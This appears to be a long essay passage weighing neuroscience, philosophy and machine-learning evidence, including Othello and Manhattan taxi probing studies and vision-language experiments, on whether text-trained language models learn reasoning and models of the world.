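As Hanna and colleagues summarise it, the paper by Mahowald and colleagues proposes that LLMs might do better if they kept formal and functional abilities as separate as the brain does. This is more modest than the claim that LLMs can't think, which the paper is sometimes taken to argue. Engineers could build the separation in, or it could emerge from training. The component view gains support if engineers have to build it in, but proponents of the route view can cite it as evidence if it emerges while a single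 network trains.

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, apply a similar division to human understanding. The language network can work out who did what to what in the sentence "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another." But a reader who wonders whether he scraped the glue off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together has built a model of the scene. Casto and colleagues propose that this deeper understanding requires the language network to pass information to other parts of the brain, such as those for reasoning about minds, objects and places.

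The evidence that the language system passes information to other brain areas is strongest for reasoning about minds. An area on the right side of the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responds when a story or silent film requires people to infer what a character believes. It does not respond to a logically similar story about a physical representation, such as an out-of-date photograph. For most other areas the evidence is preliminary, and some studies have found no sign of such a transfer. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure from behaviour how deeply someone has understood a sentence, so it is hard to show that the transfer is necessary for deep understanding.

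### What a learner can get from language

Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, think the brain scans have led people to underrate language. They say the best way to learn what language does is to vary people's access to it. Depriving a child of language would be unethical, but some deaf children grow up without exposure to a conventional sign language. These children have trouble with several cognitive tasks, including spatial reasoning and understanding what other people believe.

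People who lose language as adults do not have pronounced difficulty reasoning about other people's beliefs. Language may therefore help people develop this ability but not be necessary for using it afterwards, which makes sense if we learn what others think mostly from what they tell us. A study of healthy adults who could already do the task would not detect this contribution.

Lupyan and his co-authors also cite experiments on verbal interference, in which people try to solve a problem while doing a verbal task that keeps their language occupied. The interference makes it harder to learn rules and to attend to one feature of an object at a time. People with aphasia can have similar trouble, for example in seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Some studies have found that they also do worse on nonverbal reasoning tests.

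These findings about adults are weaker evidence than those about deaf children. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas as well, so a patient can lose language and reasoning together even if neither depends on the other. They also object that many interference experiments lack an equally difficult non-verbal task for comparison, and that repeating syllables engages areas for producing speech more than the language network. The cases of S.A. and G.S. are difficult to explain if adults need grammar to reason. But this reply does not rule out a large role for language in childhood.

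Number words illustrate the role language could play in thought. People who lack them struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live in a society that counts. Almost every child can learn a counting system, though hardly anyone could invent one alone. Lupyan et al. think that vocabulary in general works like this. Each word marks a distinction that earlier speakers found useful, so a language is a compressed store of abstractions that many people developed over a long time. A network that gets good enough at predicting text will recover much of the structure behind it, including cause and effect and how people perceive things. On this view, language is a large part of what makes human intelligence possible, which helps explain why LLMs became so general by learning from it.

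They concede that the most direct test would be to systematically compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that those trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies and a sophisticated understanding of other minds.

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Rothschild (2024) treats the recent history of AI as a rough comparison between systems with and without extensive training on language. He argues that only systems with this training can reason fairly well across many subjects and combine information from several of them in one inference. Systems without this training can drive cars or play Go, but each handles only a narrow range of tasks.

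His explanation is that language makes general inference computationally manageable. Suppose someone steals your bicycle. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a low-quality 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video also shows details such as the thief's coat and the passing traffic, but most of them don't help you work out that you will have to walk home. A system that predicts video has to find the relevant facts among the pixels before it can draw conclusions from them, whereas in text the writer has already picked them out.

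Rothschild describes systems that would prove him wrong. One is a video predictor, trained without language, that showed a strong grasp of causes, agents and numbers. Another is a game-playing system, also trained without language, that learned new games as quickly as people do. Astra's results on unfamiliar games don't count against him, because Astra is built on a language model.

But the comparison is far from controlled. Text contains billions of conclusions that people have already reached, so its advantage may come as much from its content as from its compact form. Rothschild partly accepts this, noting that LLMs can't learn a language without also learning a great deal about the world. He is also cautious about applying his argument to people, who have senses, innate abilities and far less text to learn from. His argument is compatible with Fedorenko's finding that people can think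 without language, because language could make some inferences much easier without being necessary for any of them.

### From brains to machines

In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, brought the brain research to a much wider audience with his essay *Large language mistake* in The Verge. He wrote that neuroscience shows human thinking is largely independent of language, so there is little reason to expect language models to match human intelligence as they improve. Riley described LLMs as tools that "emulate the communicative function of language", which he distinguished from thinking and reasoning. This is close to the output-channel view. Yann LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik praised the essay, and a US federal court cited it within days, according to *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply by the blogger rollofthedice2.

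The blogger accepts the neuroscience but rejects Riley's conclusion. Riley relied on a paper in which Fedorenko and her co-authors say that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought. The blogger argues that a reflection has to share some structure with the thing it reflects, so a system can learn about thought by learning from language. Even if two processes use different brain tissue, the products of one can carry information about the other.

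This objection is right, and the brain researchers' own work supports it. Casto and colleagues point out that people learn many facts through language without necessarily storing them in the language network. For example, someone can learn the causes of the First World War entirely from books and then think about them with other parts of the brain. Riley equates the brain's language network, which is named for what it does, with a large language model, which is named for what it was trained on.

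Riley also argued that people who lose language can still reason and fall in love, whereas an LLM without language would have nothing left. The blogger calls this a tautology, since a brain without neural activity would have nothing left either. A better answer is that text is a text-only model's only input and output, so removing it is like taking away a person's senses and muscles, and we would learn little about what had been going on inside.

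In a follow-up, Riley said his main point was that more linguistic data alone would not produce the machines that AI companies promise. He added that much human knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is never written down. Both points could be true even if LLMs do reason. In the reply, the blogger gave Anthropic's Claude a parody of a scientific paper in which every content word is "chicken", and Claude inferred that the original subject was probably image or video compression. This part of the reply is also weak, because the parody is famous and Claude may have read about it during training.

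### Looking for the brain's divisions inside LLMs

Researchers can also look inside an LLM for separate parts. If a network trained on text had distinct parts for reasoning, training on text would have produced more than a language module. If no one found such parts, reasoning could still be there, spread across the network or sharing parts with language.

A team from the Swiss university EPFL and MIT borrowed the neuroscientists' localizer for this search. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave 18 LLMs 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, each 12 items long. They recorded the output of every unit, meaning each value in the vector that a layer passes on. One model with eight billion adjustable numbers has 131,072 such units. For each unit they computed

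t = (mₛ − mₙ) / √(vₛ/240 + vₙ/240),

where mₛ and mₙ are its average activation for sentences and nonwords, and vₛ and vₙ are the variances. A high t means that the unit reliably responds more to sentences. They counted the top 1% of units as the model's language network.

These units responded more to ordinary language than to arithmetic or computer code, as the human network does. The team then disabled them in ten models by setting their activations to zero. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", one model produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of randomly chosen units disabled, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Disabling as little as 0.125% of the units, about 160 in the eight-billion-parameter model, caused a large drop in scores on tests of grammar and language understanding.

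The team had less success finding other networks. They looked for units resembling the multiple demand network by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for units involved in social reasoning by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about misleading photographs. Only three of ten models did worse on difficult mathematics problems when the first set was disabled than when random units were. Only four showed the expected effect on false-belief questions when the second set was disabled.

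AlKhamissi and colleagues also report a difference between models and the brain. Disabling a model's language units leaves it unable to do any task given in words, whereas S.A. and G.S. could still reason. But S.A. and G.S. would also have failed if the researchers had explained the number rules in English. A fairer comparison would be to disable a model's language units and give it only lists of numbers.

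The results for reasoning looked weaker still in a follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 LLMs and five models that also accept images, some of them much larger. Disabling the "mathematics" or "social" units did no more damage than disabling random ones. On one mathematics test, disabling the units that had responded least to the hard sums did the most damage. The supposed mathematics units even mattered more for social reasoning than the supposed social units did. The localizer may be a poor tool for finding these abilities, since comparing hard and easy additions and subtractions covers very little of what people mean by reasoning.

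Hanna and colleagues doubt the result for language as well. Some units in an LLM have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a method that looks for big differences in activation tends to pick them out. Setting these units to zero can break a model whatever their function, so the nonsense about foxes does not prove that they form a language network.

Their own method was to look for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. In five models, they found circuits for five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. If grammar had its own network, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with each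 other. The median overlap between two formal circuits was only 0.15, compared with 0.11 between a formal circuit and a functional one.

They then tried using the circuit for one task to do another. The measure was

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀),

where m is the whole model's score on the task, m_C is the score when only the circuit works normally, and m₀ is the score when nothing does. An F of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. On this measure the two groups did separate. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the reverse held for functional circuits. So the division may lie in what the parts compute, even though they share few connections. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) finds more unity within grammar than the overlap figures suggest, but it uses much the same localizer that Hanna and colleagues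 criticise.

Newer work looks for finer divisions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether LLMs separate kinds of reasoning from one another as well as from language. It uses 46 tasks in four domains, each domain matched to a different network in the human brain, and concludes that LLMs develop a modular organisation. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) takes Kean's findings as a precedent and investigates whether logic in particular can be isolated inside a model.

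Casto and her colleagues, including Fedorenko and Kanwisher, now accept that LLMs trained only on text can develop brain-like specialisations for language and for non-linguistic kinds of thinking, without anyone building them in. If they are right, "language processors" is a fair description of early LLMs but leaves out part of what later ones have learned.

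## Whether text can teach a model about the world

If a network trained only on text develops parts for non-linguistic thinking, pretraining must have produced them. But pretraining only makes the network better at predicting the next token. So the route view needs an explanation of how better prediction could lead to knowledge of the things the text is about.

### From prediction to understanding

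Pretraining adjusts the network to lower its loss,

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

This is the same sum of −log p as before, averaged over the T tokens of the training text. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A token to which the network gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, one given a probability of a half adds 1 bit, and one given a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits.

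Suppose a detective story has six suspects and its last line begins "The murderer was". A network that has learned only which words tend to follow others may predict that a suspect's name comes next, but not whose. If it gives each suspect a probability of 1/6, its loss on the name is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A better network might connect the gardener's claim to have been on a Sunday train with a remark, 200 pages earlier, that no trains run on Sundays. If the gardener is the murderer and the network gives his name a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.15 bits. To reduce the loss this far, a network has to work out who did it or reach the same answer another way.

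A network could also predict the culprit in other ways, since crime writers tend to avoid the obvious suspect and the training data may include a review that reveals the ending. Saving 2.43 bits once in a novel of 100,000 tokens lowers the average loss by only 0.000024 bits per token, so a network gains far more by first learning spelling and grammar, which affect nearly every token. The argument is persuasive because a huge body of text has so many places where working out the answer improves the prediction, including sums, diagnoses, chess games and bug reports. A network can't memorise every answer, but a general method for working them out would lower the loss on all of them.

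Yann LeCun accepts the principle of learning through prediction. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says the hope behind self-supervised learning is that a system trained to predict will come to understand the structure of whatever it is trained on. He had spent at least ten years trying to do this with video, and was surprised that such a simple kind of prediction worked so well for text. He disagrees with the route view about what the system should predict.

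The argument from prediction to understanding can be made exact for simple worlds with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that a model has fully recovered such a world if and only if, after any legal sequence of moves, its next-token predictions give some probability to every legal next move and none to any illegal one.

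Near-perfect prediction guarantees much less than perfect prediction. For example, in a version of Connect Four where two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, a program could always give each column a probability of 1/7 and keep no record of the board. If the columns were 1,000 discs tall, its suggestions would still be legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns would rarely be full. No real language model predicts perfectly, so although good prediction is a reason to look for understanding inside a model, researchers still have to check whether it is there.

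### How much data a child sees

LeCun thinks that a system trained only on text will never reach human-level intelligence, because text contains too little about the world. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports that a clip of him doing the arithmetic behind this claim was circulating on X in November 2026. He had made the same calculation in much the same words in 2025. In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He gave rather different numbers in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

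| | 2024 version | Version circulating in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 20 to 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 60 to 90 terabytes |
| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Data through the optic nerve | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| Total visual data | about 1,150 terabytes | about 115 terabytes |

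In the newer version, LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that a four-year-old has taken in as much data by sight alone as the largest language models process during pretraining. He estimated in 2024 that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read even the smaller body of text.

The figure for waking hours is reasonable. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026), which trains models on recordings of young children's daily lives, also assumes 4,000 waking hours a year. The rate for the optic nerve is much less certain. LeCun's figure fell tenfold between the two versions, which cut the child's visual data from more than fifty times the amount of text to less than twice. Common estimates of 1 to 10 megabits a second would give a total of only 7 to 72 terabytes.

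A more serious problem is that the calculation counts raw data, regardless of how much a learner could get from it. At 2 megabytes a second, an hour of looking at a blank ceiling produces 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens, or 24,000 long novels. Even in a busy room, each moment looks almost the same as the one before. Text is repetitive too, but a writer has already decided what was worth mentioning, as in Rothschild's example of the stolen bicycle.

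In Dina's paraphrase, LeCun answers that video is redundant but dense with information about how the world works. This answer has some merit. When a ball rolls across the floor, each frame is largely predictable from the ones before because of the physics that a child has to learn. But if so, kinds of data should be compared by how much a learner can discover about the world from each, which a count of bytes doesn't measure.

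Video might contain far more information about the world than text, but machines may still have learned less from it so far, because learning also depends on knowing how to extract the information. A network can assign a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite. LeCun says that nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and that most of the detail in a frame can't be predicted anyway. His company is therefore building systems that predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of the pixels.

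The comparison seems to support LeCun more strongly if we count only language. The study of children's experiences assumes 697 utterances an hour, which comes to about 11 million by age four. Even at ten words each, that is 110 million words, roughly 1/180,000 of a 20-trillion-token training set. Children clearly learn from far less language than LLMs do. Rich sensory data could be the reason, but so could abilities that evolution built in or a better way of learning from each example, and we can't tell which from LeCun's arithmetic.

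People born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they grow up to reason normally and understand a good deal about sight. The neuroscientists Marina Bedny and Rebecca Saxe, with a colleague, found that people born blind use the same brain areas as sighted people to think about others' beliefs, even beliefs formed by seeing something. This would be very hard to explain if human-level intelligence depended on that quantity of visual data.

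LeCun can reply that blind children still have touch, hearing and a body to explore with. He attaches particular importance to action, and a network in pretraining can't act on the world to see what happens. In the interview with Manyika, he says that infants work out gravity at around eight months, when many of them sit in high chairs and systematically throw their toys on the floor. A helium balloon fascinates them because it breaks the rule they have just learned.

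This reply is stronger than the arithmetic, but it replaces the original argument. If touch and movement can make up for all the missing visual data, the amount of data matters less than its kind, especially whether the learner can intervene. Text does contain the results of many interventions, since people write up experiments, repairs and failed recipes. It contains less about what everybody learns before they can write. Blindness also can't show that a mind could do without any senses. No one is known to have grown up without any, and such a person would probably never learn to think.

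### Whether thought needs senses

Some critics think that no amount of text could give a machine understanding. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in an AI system come to mean anything. He and others held that symbols need a causal connection, through the senses, to the things they stand for. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary could look up word after word without ever learning what any of them meant.

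In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, first delivered as a lecture in January 2023, the philosopher Chalmers (2024) states the resulting case against LLMs: language models lack senses, and genuine thought requires senses, so language models lack genuine thought. He challenges the premise that thought requires senses by asking us to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had any senses or even mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Because we can imagine this without any obvious contradiction, Chalmers concludes that such a being is possible unless something hidden in the nature of thought rules it out.

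He considers several candidates for this hidden something, including the theories that every concept consists partly of sensory representations and that every thought depends on some relation to the thinker's surroundings. He finds good reasons to believe these theories about some thoughts, but not all. For example, the concept of red plausibly involves what red looks like, but the concept of two does not seem to involve any visual appearance.

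A pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, and could even speculate about the laws governing an outside world. It could not fully grasp "red", "loud", "walking" or, perhaps, space. It also could not think about Barack Obama, because nothing connects it to him. Chalmers argues that language would remove this last limit, because reading sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii" would connect the thinker to Obama through the people who wrote them. Its idea of red would still be second-hand, like that of someone who has read everything about colour in a black-and-white room.

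Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Piantadosi and Hill's view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. This is plausible for "justice" or "quark", which nobody learns by having someone point to one, and text contains many such relations. Mandelkern and Linzen think that an LLM's words may refer to things because the people who wrote its training text used them that way, much as someone who has never seen the Andromeda galaxy can talk about it because others have observed it. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

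*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that LLMs get round the grounding problem without solving it. Their training text already has meaning because it comes from people who handle objects and can be held to what they say. On this view, LLMs add nothing to whatever grounding human language has, and they can lose some of it by making things up. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object to the related proposal that LLMs may have the kind of worldly knowledge people have, arguing that it treats LLMs as agents when they are only models.

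Chalmers could accept much of the first reply, since he too thinks that a linguistic community connects words to the world. The two sides disagree about whether a connection borrowed from that community is enough for understanding. This disagreement matters less to the dispute over general intelligence than it may seem, because a system with only borrowed meanings can still make discoveries. For example, it can state a new theorem in terms whose meaning people have already fixed, so the theorem does not show that the system has grounded its own symbols.

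But Chalmers's conclusion offers the route view only limited support. He rebuts one argument that LLMs can't think, but he doesn't claim that they do. A sophisticated thinker without senses might be possible even if training on text would never produce one. His pure thinkers are also weakest at reasoning about space and bodily action, where LeCun expects text-trained systems to fail.

In a passage quoted in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024), the philosopher Anders Søgaard explains why text might still preserve some of the world's structure. Words that people use together tend to refer to things that occur together, so a model's vectors for "mountain", "trail" and "camping" end up close to one another. Both sides accept that this matching structure is not enough to make a model's words refer to things. It may be enough for a model to work out what happens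 next, and researchers can test experimentally whether a model has it.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

Othello is played on a board of 64 squares. The players take turns to place black and white discs, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, such as F5, D6, C3, without showing the board or which discs changed colour. A network might learn to continue such lists from the patterns in them, or by keeping track of the board.

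Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on these lists and then tested whether its internal vectors encoded the board. For each square they trained a probe, a small separate network that takes in those vectors and predicts whether the square is black, white or empty. The probes were highly accurate. Since a probe may pick up information that the first network never uses, the team also edited the vectors to represent a different position. The first network's predictions then changed to match the edited position, which is good evidence that it was using an internal representation of the board to choose moves.

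Simpler probes, which can only take weighted sums of the values in a vector, had done badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network recorded squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Its description of a black disc therefore flipped with every turn. With the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty", simple probes worked well by the fourth layer, and a simple edit was enough to change the network's moves. This description suits the game better because the rules are the same for both players.

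These experiments are a few years old and used small networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated them with seven kinds of model, from GPT-2 to the much newer Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence for the same conclusion.

The choice of training games mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues compared two of Li's networks, one trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated ones. When they forced unexpected moves on the networks, the one trained on generated games kept playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Ordinary tests of how well the networks predicted legal moves had shown little difference between them.

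### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The same team's main experiment tested whether a network could learn a city's map from directions alone. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as "N, NW, E". One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes between actual taxi pick-up and drop-off points. A second learned from 31 million routes that were shortest under varying simulated traffic. A third learned from 91 million random walks, which take indirect paths to their destinations.

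All three networks seemed to have learned to navigate. They produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of the pairs of places that were not used in training, and the first network found the shortest path 97% of the time. The researchers then imposed detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of the resulting routes that were valid.

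| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths in varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Forcing one turn in a hundred spoiled almost a third of the first network's routes, though it would hardly trouble a driver with a map. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Even the random-walk network's map had to include streets that ran the wrong way and flyovers that don't exist. The researchers concluded that these networks were very far from recovering the street map.

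Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found a very good map. From its internal vectors they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the vectors to "teleport" the taxi to a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 200 test scenes, the network then chose the right last turn from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit.

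The network made illegal turns because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on the map. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its vector space. When the destination is still far away, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the network can mistake another intersection for the current one and take a turn that is legal only there. Training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination, while the rides used to draw the map began a median of 32 moves away, so the network had little training at such distances. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

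This corrects the 2024 study for one of the three networks. In the two trained on shortest paths, the researchers could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections to the same standard. Both networks encoded roughly which direction the destination lay in, but encoded the streets poorly. They had learned to plan excellent routes without learning much of a map, and sceptics suspect the same of LLMs more generally.

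The difference probably arises because random walks include wrong turns and what happens after them, while shortest paths contain no mistakes. Much published writing is closer to the shortest paths. A proof in a journal omits the failed attempts, and a recipe rarely mentions them. Other text, such as a long forum thread about a broken boiler, is more like a random walk. If the same is true of language, how well a model understands a subject will depend on whether people wrote down their errors as well as their results, and adding more polished text may not help much.

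Changing the prediction task can also help. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller random-walk networks, one of which had also learned to predict its own next internal state. Given an intersection and a legal turn, a probe recovered the correct next intersection in 94.8% of cases from that network and 81.9% from the other. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tests a related idea on the taxi routes by training a network to predict several tokens ahead.

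Manhattan and Othello are much simpler than the world that people write about, and the networks learned from lists of moves instead of descriptions. Vafa and colleagues also tested ordinary LLMs, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave it pairs of different clue lists that allowed exactly the same arrangements. It should have accepted the same further clues after either list, but its consistency was only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

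They took this as a sign that GPT-4 had no coherent model of the seating. The taxi network, which did poorly on the same kind of test, gives reason for caution. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place, including 94 that had failed, and found that the network represented the correct intersection internally every time. GPT-4 may likewise have represented the possible seatings and then used them unreliably, but we can't determine from its answers alone whether it did.

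## Vision joined to language models, and vision models scaled on their own

Most models that accept images began as language models, so researchers can test whether reasoning learned from text also works on pictures. It should if training on text produces general reasoning. If language is only one faculty, as the analogy with computer vision holds, a language model should add little to a visual problem beyond a fluent answer. Researchers have also scaled up models that generate video to see whether they also become general problem-solvers.

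### How engineers add sight to a language model

The usual method starts with a language model trained on text and a pretrained vision encoder, such as CLIP. The encoder divides an image into small squares and outputs a vector for each one, reflecting both what is in the square and what surrounds it.

A language model can't use these vectors as they are, because it has only learned to process vectors that represent tokens of text. Engineers therefore train a small network g, called a projector, to convert each encoder vector vᵢ into a new vector hᵢ = g(vᵢ) of the same length as a token's vector. The language model then receives h₁, …, hₙ followed by the user's question, and continues the text as usual.

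Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a standard version of this method in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, with 576 vectors per image. They first trained only the projector, on a million captioned images, and left the other two networks unchanged. The usual loss for this stage is the pretraining loss, except that the language model receives the image's vectors before predicting the caption's tokens. The projector can lower this loss only by producing vectors that help predict the caption. In the second stage, they trained the language model further on 3.5 million instructions with good responses, about 2 million of which included an image.

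Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that joining vision to a language model basically produces an LLM with "a little pseudo visual cortex grafted to it". In this design, the language model does the reasoning and vision is an attached module.

The design doesn't prove that the reasoning came from text, because the model might have learned to solve visual problems in the second stage, which includes such problems with their answers. To find out, researchers have to change the text a model learns from and keep everything else the same.

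### Reasoning learned from text and used on pictures

Han and his colleagues, at Meta and Oxford, did this in over 100 controlled experiments that took 500,000 hours of processor time. In each one they trained a language model from scratch on text alone, added sight by the same two stages, and tested it on 16 sets of questions about images. They sorted the tests into four groups. The scores below are for one of their models, with all its visual training data included:

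| Group | What the questions require | Score |
|---|---|---|
| General | Recognising things and applying everyday knowledge | 38.0% |
| Knowledge | Solving science and mathematics problems that come with pictures | 25.8% |
| Text and charts | Reading words and numbers in an image | 17.7% |
| Vision-centric | Counting, judging spatial relations, solving visual puzzles | 43.5% |

For the main experiment, they used another language model to mark which passages in a pool of about 300 billion tokens of text contained reasoning, in code, mathematics or science, and which described how things look. They then trained models with three billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, varying the share of reasoning text from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points.

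Performance on the visual questions rose steadily until reasoning text made up 75% of the mixture, then levelled off. A small amount of text describing the visual world was crucial, but adding more soon made little difference. Visual descriptions within the reasoning text cannot easily explain its benefit, because only 3.7% of its passages of computer code described anything visual.

The trend also held across three vision encoders. The default encoder was trained on captioned images, so language may already have shaped its output. The other two, DINOv2 and MAE, were trained on images without captions. On the questions that needed the most reasoning, scores rose in nearly the same way with all three.

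The effect of reasoning text was less consistent on questions that mostly required perception, varying from one encoder to another. Performance on these questions also fell most when the team removed perception examples from the visual training. Removing visual reasoning examples caused only modest drops. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the team removed 1.8 million perception examples but only 0.6 million reasoning examples. Still, it fits the other evidence that these models got much of their reasoning from text and much of their perception from the encoder and the visual training.

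Han and colleagues conclude that a language model's contribution to vision has at least two parts, one for perception and one for reasoning, but their statistical evidence is weak. Across 105 of the three-billion-parameter models, the correlation was 0.37 between the general scores and the text-and-chart scores, and 0.33 between the knowledge scores and the vision-centric scores. Correlations between tests from different pairs were close to zero or slightly negative. With a correlation of 0.37, one ranking accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. If each pair of tests measured a single ability, the two rankings would probably match much more closely, unless the tests were very noisy.

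The low scores in the table are a bigger problem. A score of 25.8% is about what guessing would earn on four-option questions, though not every question in the group has four options. The team also asked models to explain their answers and had another model judge the explanations. When code rose from none of the reasoning mixture to all of it, the share of logically sound explanations increased from 4.5% to 9.5%, so more than 90% were still unsound. The explanations also became more than six times as long, so some of what carried over from code may have been a habit of writing out steps.

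Some of the effects were small. In the team's search for the best recipe, average scores across 30 mixtures ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and the researchers used a single random seed throughout, so some of these differences may be luck. Han and colleagues show that models can answer some visual questions from the wording alone, so a better text model may sometimes score higher just by guessing better.

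They did test their recipe on a larger scale, with two models of seven billion adjustable numbers, each trained on a trillion tokens. The one trained on more code and mathematics scored 38.6% on the visual tests, against 37.3% for the other. It also became better at predicting text, after lagging for the first 600 billion tokens. The sweep of models from 340 million to 13 billion adjustable numbers used only ordinary web text, so it can't show whether the benefit of reasoning text grows with model size. In that sweep, larger models and more text generally improved the visual scores, but scores for reading words and charts depended much more on model size than on the amount of text.

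These experiments are good evidence that learning to reason from text causes some improvement in visual reasoning, since only the text changed. This is hard to reconcile with the output-channel view, and with the idea that language models are narrow in the way ImageNet classifiers were. But most of the models learned from roughly a thousandth as much text as the largest current ones, and they did poorly on the tasks. The experiments therefore can't show whether reasoning learned from text is enough for human-level visual reasoning, or whether it stops helping well before that.

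### Whether text and image models converge

Since a small projector works so well, the two networks it joins probably organise the world in related ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, and on this view photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same world.

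Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, describe the original test and then criticise it. Huh's team took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image i, they found the k other images whose vectors were closest to it in a vision model, a set we can call Aᵢ. They then found the k captions closest to its caption in a language model, Bᵢ. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

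s = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k,

where n is the number of images. A score of 1 means that both models always pick the same neighbours.

With k set to 10, Koepke and colleagues got a score of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. That is an average of 1.35 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh's team had also found that better language models matched vision models more closely, although the language models had not been trained on images. Some people took this to mean that developers could train on text alone, since every kind of data would lead to the same representations.

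Koepke and colleagues object that a collection of 1,024 images is too sparse to test this. If it contains only two cars, both models will pair them because nothing else is closer. In a collection of 15 million web images, the agreement score fell to 0.008. The vision model could now match a car to one photographed from the same angle, while the language model matched its caption to one naming the same make. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection for each image, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within each category differently. They also found that the benefit of a stronger language model levels off among recent models.

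In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues attributed part of this levelling-off to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture. They compared 21 language models using images with careful human descriptions. The correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its alignment with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 on the Wikipedia images. It was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' content seems to have mattered more than their length.

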